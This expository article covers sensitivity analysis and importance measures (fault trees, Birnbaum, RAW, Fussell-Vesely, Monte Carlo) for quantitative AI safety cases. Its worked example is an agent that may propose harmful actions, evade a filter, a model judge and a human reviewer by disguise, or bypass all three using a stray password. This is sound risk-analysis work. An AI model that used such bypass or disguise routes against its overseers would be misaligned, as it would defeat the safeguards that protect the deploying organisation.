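# Sensitivity analysis in quantitative safety cases for AI systems

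## What a quantitative safety case calculates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In a quantitative safety case, the argument includes a probability. For an AI system behind several protections, this is the probability that all of them fail on the same occasion. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a calculated result, in this case that probability, changes when the inputs or assumptions change.

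### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Instead of prescribing rules and checking compliance, regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them. Under a much-cited definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56, the argument in a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The operating environment matters for AI because a safety case for a coding agent inside a closed network does not carry over to the same model on the open internet.

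Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have since borrowed the idea. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

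Safety engineers have reservations about this borrowing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI literature mostly argues that a finished model is safe to release, whereas older industries build the case from early design through to decommissioning. The objection also applies to numbers, because a probability that a developer calculates only once, at release, describes the system as it was then.

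Many safety cases make a yes-or-no claim, for instance that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. An example of a numerical claim comes from aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use this example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to argue for similar thresholds in AI. They calculate risk by multiplying how often something sets off a dangerous sequence of events by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the harm that results. That probability comes from a calculation about layers of protection.

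### An agent, three layers and a bypass

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools. An agent working inside a company might occasionally propose a harmful action, such as deleting the backups. Each such proposal is a *demand*, an occasion when the protections have to work. A *layer* is a protective measure that can stop the action, and its *miss rate* is the probability that it fails to do so on a given demand.

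The company has three layers:

- A, a rule filter, with a miss rate of 0.1
- B, a second model that judges proposed actions, with a miss rate of 0.05
- C, a human reviewer, with a miss rate of 0.2

The agent might also bypass all three layers, an event D with a probability of 0.0005 per demand. For example, it might use a password left in a script to reach the live system directly. The harmful action executes if A, B and C all miss it, or if D occurs. These numbers are invented for illustration.

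AI systems are ordinarily protected by several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers such as sandboxing (running the model in a sealed-off environment) and monitoring, which are combined so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. A quantitative safety case estimates how much protection the layers provide together.

### From layers to a probability

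An analyst can answer this with a *fault tree*, which works backward from the failure that matters, the *top event*. The analyst traces its possible causes step by step down to *basic events*, which need no further breakdown. Gates join the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs only one. In the example, the top event is "a harmful action executes". It is the output of an OR gate with two inputs: the bypass D and a *joint miss*, in which all the layers miss the same action. The joint miss is the output of an AND gate over A, B and C.

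Each gate has a formula, here in the form that Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) gives for self-driving vehicles and similar machines:

P(AND) = P₁ × P₂ × P₃

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

Both formulas assume *independence*: one layer's miss tells nothing about another's, and the bypass tells nothing about the layers. With small letters for the four probabilities, the AND gate gives

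abc = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

and the OR gate then gives

P = d + (1 − d)abc = 0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.001 = 0.0014995

or 0.0015 per demand after rounding. If the agent proposes ten harmful actions a year, the expected number that execute is about 0.015 a year, roughly one in 67 years.

Analysts usually approximate the probability of the top event using *minimal cut sets*. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one event were removed. The example has two, {D} and {A, B, C}. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the usual procedure, which is to add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here the sum is 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015. This double-counts the case in which the bypass occurs and all three layers would also have missed, but with probabilities this small the resulting overestimate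 of 0.0000005 is harmless.

Cut sets are useful even before anyone has estimated probabilities for the events in them. A set with a single member, like {D}, shows that one event is enough to defeat the whole system. A set whose members resemble each other shows that the system may have less redundancy than it appears to, because a single cause could produce all of the events. NASA's example is a group of identical valves, which one manufacturing defect can disable together. Two AI monitors built on the same underlying model seem to carry a similar risk.

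An *event tree* runs the other way. It starts from an initiating event, here the agent's proposal, and follows what happens next, branch by branch. Suppose that the layers act in order and that an action which one layer stops goes no further:

| Path | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass D occurs | 0.0005 | executes |
| No bypass, A stops the action | 0.9995 × 0.9 = 0.89955 | stopped |
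| No bypass, A misses, B stops it | 0.9995 × 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.09495 | stopped |
| No bypass, A and B miss, C stops it | 0.9995 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.00400 | stopped |
| No bypass, A, B and C all miss | 0.9995 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00100 | executes |

The two paths that end in execution add up to 0.0014995, as before. The event tree also shows the order of events, which makes it easier to see than in the fault tree that each probability must be conditional on everything earlier in its path. The human reviewer, C, sees only about one in 200 harmful actions, all of which have already got past a filter and a model. The tree should therefore use C's miss rate on those actions. Using 0.2 is correct only if they are no harder to spot than the rest, which is a more concrete form of the independence assumption.

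Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that the traditional version of these trees is enough for AI. An engineer can break a power grid into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided that way, and a capable system may find failure paths that are missing from the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, to precise probabilities. Edge Case Research objects more narrowly that a single failure probability is fine for hardware but not for software or machine-learning components, and replaces it with a histogram.

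Part of this criticism does not apply to the example, because its fault tree divides the protections around the model into parts but treats the model as a single unit. The rest still applies. The model judge's miss rate of 0.05 is an average over some collection of harmful actions, and an agent that learns which actions get through will not choose from that collection at random. A fault tree also includes only the causes of one top event that the analyst thought realistic, so it omits any bypass that nobody imagined.

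### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a separate question of confidence

*Aleatory* uncertainty is chance variation from one demand to the next. Even if every miss rate were known exactly, nobody could be sure whether the reviewer would catch the next harmful action. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge about something fixed, such as whether the reviewer's long-run miss rate is 0.2 or 0.3. More testing can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

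The figure of 0.0015 is a probability per demand, so it already expresses the aleatory uncertainty. It does not show how well anyone knows a, b, c and d. Nuclear analysts divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued guidance on the subject as NUREG-1855. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input values. Model uncertainty arises where several ways of modelling something are defensible and none is clearly right. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out, whether or not the analysts know of the gap.

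For advanced AI, a large share of the uncertainty is epistemic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) attributes this to a lack of historical data, outsiders' poor access to the systems, and developers' practice of fitting billions of variables to data without specifying the models' internal logic.

Confidence in the argument is separate from the probability of failure, but easy to confuse with it because both are numbers between 0 and 1. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) explains the difference with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If past forecasts of sun came true 19 times in 20, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence, which describes the forecasting rather than the weather. Similarly, "the top event has a probability below 0.002 per demand" is a claim about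 the system, and a reader might hold it with 95% confidence or with 60%.

High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach when every component has to hold. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with only seven such components. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one (0.993^7 ≈ 0.952). They treated the seven as independent. An argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might need less confidence in each line. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

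Murray and colleagues accept that part of the difficulty applies to their own method, but they are more hopeful. They expect that ranges for every input, combined by Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws from those ranges), will still support claims with high confidence. That seems reasonable for doubts about input values, but random draws from the ranges for a, b, c and d cannot reveal a mistake in the tree that joins them.

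A small chance that the argument is wrong can add more to the estimated risk than the calculated probability does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is badly wrong, in that B and C stop nothing and only the rule filter works. In that case, the top event would have a probability of about 0.1. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.0064 per demand. This is more than four times the calculated figure, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

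### What an analyst can vary

The simplest change is to a *parameter*, one of the input values. If the reviewer misses 40% of harmful actions instead of 20%, the joint miss doubles to 0.002 and the top event rises from 0.0015 to 0.0025.

A *dependence assumption* can change while all the miss rates stay the same. Suppose the reviewer, C, still misses 0.2 of harmful actions overall, but misses half of those that A and B have both missed, because the same disguise works against all three. The joint miss becomes 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and the top event comes to 0.0030. Separate tests of A, B and C would give the same results as before.

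The last candidate is the *structure* of the model, meaning which events it contains and how the gates join them. The tree above assumes that B can block an action by itself and that C reviews whatever B lets through. Suppose the company in fact wired it differently: B only flags suspicious actions, C reviews the flagged ones and decides, and anything without a flag goes ahead. An action that gets past A now executes if B misses it, or if B flags it and C then waves it through. With the same miss rates, and independence as before, that has a probability of

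0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.024

and with the bypass included the top event reaches about 0.0245, sixteen times the base figure. An AND gate has turned into an OR gate, and no input value has moved at all.

The sizes of these jumps depend on the changes chosen, so they do not show that structure always matters most. The NRC acknowledges that no precise line separates parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty. It treats common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components, as a matter of modelling assumptions. But an analyst can turn a dependence assumption into a parameter by adding C's miss rate, given that A and B have missed, to the tree, and can then vary it like any other parameter. Varying only a, b, c and d does not test independence.

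Touzet and colleagues observe that the public literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between event probabilities. The method as a whole is also unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and presents an agenda of open questions.

Suppose the company will accept at most 0.002 per demand. The base figure of 0.0015 passes, but all three variants fail. A reader given only the base figure could not know this, or know which input the figure rests on. Suppose also that a second company's layers never all miss the same action, but its bypass has a probability of 0.0015. Its safety case would report the same result. Better reviewers would lower the risk at the first company but not at the second, which could lower it only by closing the bypass. Importance measures distinguish such cases by ranking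 components by their effect on the probability of the top event.

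## Importance measures for layers and components

Reliability engineers use about half a dozen importance measures, and two of them can rank the same components in opposite orders. All of them start from the formula for the top event. The analyst changes the probability of a basic event slightly, sets it to 1 (the event always happens), or sets it to 0 (it never happens). In the formulas below, pᵢ is the probability of basic event i, and P is the probability of the top event, which is 0.0014995 in the running example. P(i = 1) and P(i = 0) are the values of P when pᵢ is 1 and 0, respectively.

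### Small changes in one probability

*Birnbaum importance*, named after Z. W. Birnbaum, who published it in 1969, is the slope of P with respect to one probability:

Birnbaum = ∂P/∂pᵢ

For the rule filter, A, the slope of d + (1 − d)abc is (1 − d)bc = 0.9995 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.0100, so P rises by 0.0001 if the filter's miss rate rises by 0.01, from 0.10 to 0.11. The same calculation gives slopes of 0.0200 for the model judge, 0.0050 for the human reviewer and 0.999 for the bypass.

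Borgonovo (2006) explains in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* that when the basic events are independent, the slope also equals P(i = 1) − P(i = 0). This difference is the probability that the component determines the outcome. The filter determines it only when no bypass occurs and the other two layers both miss, which happens on about one demand in 100.

The filter's own miss rate does not appear in (1 − d)bc. A filter that misses 1% of harmful actions has the same Birnbaum importance as one that misses 90%, and critics of the measure have concentrated on this. *Criticality importance* brings the component's own probability back in:

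Criticality = (∂P/∂pᵢ) × pᵢ / P

This is the percentage change in P for a 1% change in pᵢ, which economists call an elasticity. It is 0.667 for each of the three layers and 0.333 for the bypass.

Criticality has no units, so an analyst can use it to compare probabilities with other kinds of input. If the agent proposes ten harmful actions a year, the expected number that execute each year is 10 × P, and the number of proposals has a criticality of 1. Training the agent to propose 10% fewer harmful actions lowers the expected number by 10%, while cutting the filter's miss rate by 10% lowers it by 6.7%. Borgonovo warns against making this comparison with Birnbaum importance, because the slopes for a yearly frequency and a probability are in different units.

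### Components that always fail or never fail

*Risk achievement worth*, or RAW, is the factor by which P grows if the event is certain:

RAW = P(i = 1) / P

A layer could fail every time because it is down for maintenance or because an attacker has found a phrasing that always gets past it. If the filter always fails, P is 0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.01 = 0.0105, so the filter's RAW is 7.0.

*Risk reduction worth*, or RRW, is the factor by which P shrinks if the event never happens:

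RRW = P / P(i = 0)

A perfect filter would leave only the bypass, so the filter's RRW is 0.0014995 / 0.0005, or 3.0. Some authors, including Borgonovo, use the inverse ratio, which would be 0.33 here, so figures from different reports may not be comparable.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the present risk that involves the component. The analyst takes the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, and divides it by P:

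Fussell-Vesely = P(at least one cut set containing i) / P

The filter belongs to one minimal cut set, {A, B, C}, with a probability of 0.001, which gives an importance of 0.667. This matches the criticality value to three decimal places.

These measures are closely related. In the example, P is a linear function of each separate probability, so criticality equals 1 − 1/RRW, and Birnbaum importance equals P × (RAW − 1/RRW). An analyst who has Fussell-Vesely and RAW can calculate the others without running the model again. This saves a lot of work with a nuclear plant model, where a single accident sequence can contain more than a thousand basic events.

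### Differential importance

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the *differential importance measure*, or DIM. Here every probability moves a little at once, and DIM is the share of the resulting change in P that comes from one of them:

DIM = (∂P/∂pᵢ × dpᵢ) / Σⱼ (∂P/∂pⱼ × dpⱼ)

The analyst chooses the small changes, dpᵢ. DIM ranks components in the same order as Birnbaum importance if all the probabilities change by the same amount, and in the same order as criticality if they all change by the same percentage. An analyst who ranks by either of these older measures therefore makes an assumption, usually unstated, about which changes are comparable.

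The values for the running example are:

| Measure | A, rule filter | B, model judge | C, human reviewer | D, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.999 |
| Criticality | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| RAW | 7.0 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 667 |
| RRW | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| DIM, equal amounts | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.966 |
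| DIM, equal percentages | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

### Why three different layers tie

The reviewer misses four times as many harmful actions as the judge, yet their Fussell-Vesely values are identical because the three layers share one cut set. Its probability is the product abc, so halving any factor halves the product and lowers P to 0.0010. Criticality, RRW and DIM for equal percentage changes tie for the same reason, so the company can't use them to choose which layer to work on.

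Equal absolute changes do separate the layers. Lowering a miss rate by 0.01 reduces P by 0.0002 for the judge, 0.0001 for the filter and 0.00005 for the reviewer. But within a single cut set, each layer's Birnbaum importance is roughly abc divided by its own miss rate, so this ranking only lists the layers from lowest miss rate to highest. A reduction of 0.01 also means removing a fifth of the judge's misses but only a twentieth of the reviewer's, so it may be much easier to achieve for the reviewer.

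The company needs to know how much work each improvement would take, and no importance measure includes this. Suppose a month of work would halve the reviewer's miss rate but reduce the judge's by only a tenth. That month would bring P down to 0.0010 if spent on the reviewer, and to 0.0014 if spent on the judge. Improving the reviewer is the better choice, even though the reviewer has the lowest Birnbaum importance of the four.

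RAW is more useful for deciding what to do during an outage. P is 0.0205 without the judge, 0.0105 without the filter, and 0.0055 without the reviewer, all above the company's limit of 0.002. To stay within that limit, the company would have to stop the agent whenever any layer is down.

### Why the smallest contributor can matter most

The bypass accounts for a third of the current risk and ranks last by both Fussell-Vesely and RRW. A company that prioritized safety spending by these rankings would address the bypass last. But the bypass ranks first by a wide margin on Birnbaum importance and RAW, because no other layer protects against it. Raising its probability by 0.01 increases P from 0.0015 to about 0.0115, while the same rise in the judge's miss rate increases P only to 0.0017.

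P would reach the limit of 0.002 if the judge's miss rate rose from 0.05 to 0.075, or if the probability of a bypass rose by just 0.0005, which is one extra bypass in 2,000 demands. Closing the bypass completely would lower P by a third, to 0.0010. Keeping the bypass from becoming more likely, perhaps by searching scripts for stray passwords every week, seems at least as valuable as making it less likely.

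RAW has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how likely the event is. Any event that can cause the top event on its own has a RAW of 1/P. If the bypass had a probability of one in a billion, its RAW would be about 1,000, higher than it is now, while its Fussell-Vesely importance would be about one in a million. Analysts usually read the two together, using Fussell-Vesely to see which events contribute to the risk today and RAW to see which would raise it substantially if they became more likely.

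Such disagreements also occur in larger models. Borgonovo compared rankings of 20 basic events from a published analysis of a nuclear plant. The top event by criticality importance was seventh by Birnbaum importance, and the top event by Birnbaum importance was fifteenth by criticality importance. The correlation between the two rankings, with most weight given to the top ranks, was −0.32. The original analysis did not report the 20 underlying probabilities, so Borgonovo invented them. The comparison therefore shows that such reversals can occur, but not how often.

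### Thresholds in nuclear regulation

Nuclear plants have used importance measures for decades to decide which equipment deserves the most attention. These measures are based on risk, which usually means the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core. In 2004 the NRC adopted a rule, section 50.69, that lets operators drop some special requirements for equipment of low safety significance. The NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) accept a sorting method that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, published in 2005 as the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline*.

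Under the NEI method, a component is a candidate for the "safety-significant" group if it exceeds any of three thresholds:

- a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, summed over all the ways in which the component can fail
- a RAW above 2 for any single failure of the component
- a RAW above 20 for any common-cause event that includes it

NEI gives the example of a valve with six failure modes, three of its own and three shared with one or both of two similar valves. The Fussell-Vesely values add up to 0.01082, which is above the threshold. The highest RAW for the valve alone is 1.7, low enough to count as unimportant, but the shared failure of all three valves has a RAW of 54. The valve is therefore a candidate because of both its Fussell-Vesely total and the RAW of the shared failure, and the shared failure makes the other two valves candidates as well.

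Before a component below all three thresholds can get lighter treatment, the analysts repeat the calculation with human error rates at the high and low ends of their ranges, do the same for common-cause failures, and then repeat it assuming that no equipment is ever out for maintenance. An expert panel then considers these results and other information about the plant and makes the final decision.

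The result is a grid with four boxes, because the older division into "safety-related" and other equipment stays in place. The NRC relaxes special requirements for equipment labelled safety-related that contributes little to safety, although that equipment must still be able to do its job. Another box is for equipment that was not labelled safety-related but turns out to matter. The bypass in the running example would belong there. A company's list of AI safeguards would probably include the filter, the judge and the reviewer, but could easily omit password management, which keeps the bypass rare.

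The numerical thresholds do not carry over, because they select every event in the running example, which has only three layers and a bypass. Each event has a Fussell-Vesely importance more than sixty times the threshold and a RAW above 2. Thresholds this low are useful for sorting hundreds or thousands of components, most of which hardly matter.

The thresholds for these measures are partly a matter of convention, even within the nuclear industry. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, reviewed the practice in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if it had a risk achievement worth (RAW) above 2 and a Fussell-Vesely value above 0.005. A RAW above 100 or a Fussell-Vesely value above 0.1 was also enough by itself. Other applications used different numbers, and the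 committee wrote that it was unknown how these choices related to the frequency of core damage.

The appendix on importance measures in the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174*, from 1998, contains a similar objection, that thresholds should depend on a plant's base risk instead of being the same for every plant. In the running example, if the base risk is 0.0015, a component with a RAW of 2 can push P to 0.0030, which is above the company's limit. If the base risk is 0.0005, the same RAW leads to 0.0010, which is acceptable.

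The 2006 guidelines are still in force, although an NRC review in June 2025 identified issues for future consideration. Probabilistic models are playing a larger role in US nuclear licensing. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for commercial reactors. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, probabilistic risk assessment is largely complementary under the older rules but central to safety classification under Part 53.

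### Groups of components

All the measures except DIM describe one component at a time, but many decisions affect several. A new version of the agent might be better at disguising harmful actions from the filter, the judge and the reviewer. A failure of the logging service might leave both the judge and the reviewer with nothing to read.

*Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998) found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group. In the running example, the judge has a RAW of 13.7 and the reviewer 3.7. If both fail, only the filter is left and P rises to 0.1005, so the pair has a RAW of 67, which is neither the sum nor the product of the separate values. The filter and the judge together have a RAW of 134, and all three layers have a RAW of 667, the same as the bypass.

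A perfect filter has an RRW of 3.0, and adding a perfect judge leaves it at 3.0 because one perfect layer already eliminates the joint miss.

Fussell-Vesely importance can be calculated for a group of events, but the calculation depends on the gate that joins them. For events under the same AND gate, the group has the same importance as each member, so the three layers together account for 0.667 of the risk, not three times that. For events under the same OR gate, the group's importance is the sum of its members' values.

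Screening can go wrong in the OR case. Suppose that the bypass consists of 100 stray passwords, each with a probability of 0.000005 per demand. Each password then has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.0033, below the nuclear threshold. An analyst who used only that measure would dismiss each password individually, and so dismiss a third of the risk. The NRC describes this danger in general terms, and asks operators to show the cumulative effect of a change on all the components it affects. The analyst would have caught the passwords by using RAW, because any one of them can defeat the whole system.

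Birnbaum importance and criticality have no group version, because a partial derivative describes a change in one variable at a time. DIM can be applied to groups, and a group's DIM is exactly the sum of its members' values. For equal percentage changes, the filter and the judge each have a DIM of 0.286, so their joint DIM is 0.57.

That sum is accurate only for small changes. If the company halves the miss rates of both the filter and the judge, the joint miss falls to a quarter of its value and P falls by 0.00075, whereas adding the two separate reductions of 0.0005 gives 0.0010. The error is more dangerous when miss rates rise. Doubling both raises P to 0.0045, but adding the separate increases gives only 0.0035. For large changes to several layers, it is safer to recalculate P from the formula with the new values.

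### Point estimates and missing causes

The tables so far are calculated as if the estimates 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.0005 were exact. An error in one component's estimate also distorts the importance of the others. Suppose the company believes its reviewer misses only 1% of harmful actions when it actually misses 20%. P then appears to be 0.00055, and the filter's RAW drops from 7.0 to 1.8. The filter therefore looks unimportant by the nuclear criterion for RAW, even though only the estimate for the reviewer was wrong.

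The NRC describes the same effect for recovery actions, in which plant staff correct a failure after it happens. If analysts assume that these actions almost always succeed, the equipment involved in the same accidents ranks low. The NRC suggests removing all recovery actions from the model to see whether the ranking changes. An AI developer could apply this check to human review by setting the reviewer's miss rate to 1 and recalculating the importance of everything else.

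Cheok and colleagues thought uncertain estimates raised doubts about the robustness of conclusions drawn from importance measures. NEI was less concerned, and cited a study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, which concluded that the measures and the required sensitivity studies together dealt with the problem adequately. NEI also noted that the ranges in plant models tend to be fairly narrow. This is little reassurance for AI safeguards, whose miss rates have no comparable operating record. An analyst can attach ranges to the inputs, but ranking inputs by their uncertainty requires different tools.

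Causes missing from the model are harder to deal with. An unknown bypass has no importance value, and leaving it out inflates the values of the known components. Suppose the agent has a second way around the layers, with a probability of 0.003 per demand. The true P is then 0.0045, the filter's share of the risk is 0.22 instead of 0.667, and the judge's RAW is 5.2 instead of 13.7. Birnbaum importance barely changes because it is not divided by P, which is a good reason to report it beside the ratios when the list of causes is probably incomplete.

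The RAW can also come out too low because software for large models often discards cut sets with very low probabilities. Discarding them makes little difference to P. But a cut set may be negligible only because one of its components is very reliable, and the cut set's probability rises sharply once the analyst assumes that this component has failed. If the software has discarded the cut set, the RAW leaves out this increase. NEI therefore advises operators to check the discarded cut sets, or to solve the whole model again with the component failed.

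An AI system's list of components may go out of date quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and new releases can change how a model makes decisions, whereas the equipment in a conventional plant follows fixed physics and hard-coded rules. An importance ranking for the model judge applies to one version of the judge and one version of the agent it monitors.

### Recalculating instead of ranking

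The NRC and the ACRS preferred to calculate directly how a decision would change the risk. They accepted importance measures as a substitute when the effect was hard to quantify, such as the effect of stricter paperwork for a pump. The running example has only four inputs, so direct calculation takes almost no effort. The company can list each option, such as a better reviewer, a password scan or a day without the judge, and compute P for it. Importance measures are still a useful summary, and they will matter more as AI safety cases grow.

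Recalculation may involve more than setting one probability to 1, and Borgonovo repeats a nuclear engineer's advice to adjust everything else the failure would affect. If the filter fails, for instance, ten times as many harmful actions reach the judge and the reviewer. An overloaded reviewer might miss 30% of them instead of 20%, which would raise the filter's RAW from 7.0 to 10.3.

The structure of the model can matter just as much. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) calculated importance measures for a self-driving car's perception system, using made-up but realistic data. The system uses two sensors to detect objects, and can miss an object under conditions such as heavy traffic or partial concealment. Concealment ranked third of four by Birnbaum importance in a fault tree with independent causes, but first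 in a network that let concealment depend on traffic and object size.

The same comparison gives reason to doubt a very large RRW. In the fault tree, eliminating heavy traffic removed the failure completely, so its RRW was infinite. In the network, where the gates were also slightly imperfect, its RRW was 3.6. Gansch and colleagues add that importance values need careful interpretation when causes are linked, because a component can then look influential merely because of a shared cause.

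For decisions with a fixed limit, *Deciding with thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) combines the acceptable level of risk and the value of further information in a single measure. An analyst can calculate it from risk achievement worth (RAW) and risk reduction worth (RRW) without extra model runs.

*Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (Youngblood, 1998) compares importance measures with Top Event Prevention Analysis, which does without them. The analyst instead looks for combinations of successes that prevent the top event. In the running example, the bypass must not occur and at least one of the three layers must work. Each of the three minimal combinations therefore includes one working layer and no bypass, so the safety case can rely on any of the layers to stop a harmful action but has no substitute for controlling the bypass. The ACRS thought the approach might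 suit defence in depth, the practice of not relying on any single protection.

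## Finding which uncertain inputs matter most

Importance measures treat every miss rate as exactly known, and most of them rank the three layers of the running example equally. But a company usually knows some of its miss rates much better than others. For example, it may have tried thousands of actions on the rule filter but only a few dozen hard cases on the model judge. To find out which estimate is worth improving, an analyst gives each input a range and calculates how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each.

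Suppose the company settles on these ranges:

| Layer | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Ratio of 95th percentile to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule filter | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B, model judge | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| C, human reviewer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

Each range is a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the miss rate follows a bell curve. The true value is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The bypass stays fixed at 0.0005 for now.

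### Monte Carlo propagation

*Monte Carlo simulation* turns these ranges into a distribution for the top event. A computer draws a value for each of a, b and c, calculates P from the usual formula, and repeats this thousands of times. For their AI risk models, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input, fit a distribution to each answer, and draw from those distributions.

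In the running example, half of the draws give a P above 0.0015, as expected. The middle 90% range from about 0.0007 to 0.0071, and 36% of all draws are above the company's limit of 0.002. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error on that 36% is about half a percentage point.

The mean of the draws is 0.0024, well above the median, because a few draws with high miss rates pull it up. Given the company's uncertainty, the mean is also the probability that the next harmful action executes. The base figure is within the limit but the mean exceeds it, so anyone writing a safety case has to state which figure the limit applies to.

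Lognormal distributions have no upper bound, so about one draw in 900 gives the judge a miss rate above 1, which is impossible. Capping those draws at 1 hardly changes any result here, but it would matter for a layer with a higher median or a wider range.

So far this is only *uncertainty analysis*, which describes how uncertain the result is. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reserve the term *sensitivity analysis* for the next step, dividing that uncertainty among the inputs. They complain that modellers often confuse the two. They had searched for papers on sensitivity analysis, but 24 of the 280 they reviewed contained only an uncertainty analysis.

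### One input at a time

The method that needs the least computation is to set each input in turn to the low and high ends of its range while keeping the others at their medians. This takes two calculations per input plus one for the base case, or seven for the three layers.

| Input | P at 5th percentile | P at 95th percentile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, model judge | 0.0007 | 0.0055 | 0.0048 |
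| A, rule filter | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| C, human reviewer | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

A *tornado chart* shows these results as horizontal bars, ordered from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom. It is easy to read, and every change in P has an obvious cause because only one input changes at a time.

Its weakness is that it never combines bad values. The highest P in the table is 0.0055, but P exceeds 0.0071 in 5% of the simulation's draws. If all three miss rates are at their 95th percentiles, which is very unlikely, P is 0.0205.

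Saltelli and colleagues argue that varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. They picture the possible input values as a cube with the base case at its centre. Moving one input at a time only tests points within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, so it never reaches the corners. This sphere fills about half of the cube when there are three inputs, but only 0.25% when there are ten.

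Their review covered highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. Among the sensitivity analyses they could classify, 42% varied one input at a time. This is a mistake only if the model is nonlinear, and often they could not tell whether it was. In a 2017 version of the review, 57 papers clearly used the method on a nonlinear model, and 125 were unclear about the method or the model. The share of flawed papers is therefore 20% if all the unclear ones were sound, 37% if they are left out, and 65% if lack of clarity counts as a flaw. The 65% figure seems too high as an estimate of wrong results, but even 20% is a lot for papers that other researchers copy.

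The usual defence is that the method is adequate for some models, and Saltelli and colleagues accept this for linear ones. The joint miss, abc, is a product, so its logarithm is a plain sum:

log(abc) = log a + log b + log c

On this scale, each layer's effect does not depend on the others, and a tornado chart ranks the layers correctly, though it still understates the total range. For a small fault tree with a known formula, the chart is a reasonable summary as long as a simulation accompanies it. Saltelli and colleagues often found charts and simulations combined this way in medicine and economics, but saw little value in it, because an analyst who has already run the simulation can rank the inputs from the same draws.

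### Morris screening

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a method that still moves one input at a time, but from many starting points. For each starting point x and each input i, the analyst calculates an *elementary effect*:

EEᵢ = [f(x with xᵢ increased by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

Here f is the model, and Δ is a fixed step along the range of the input. The average size of an input's elementary effects measures how much the input influences the output. A large spread in those effects means that the influence varies across the input space, because the model is nonlinear in that input or because the input interacts with others.

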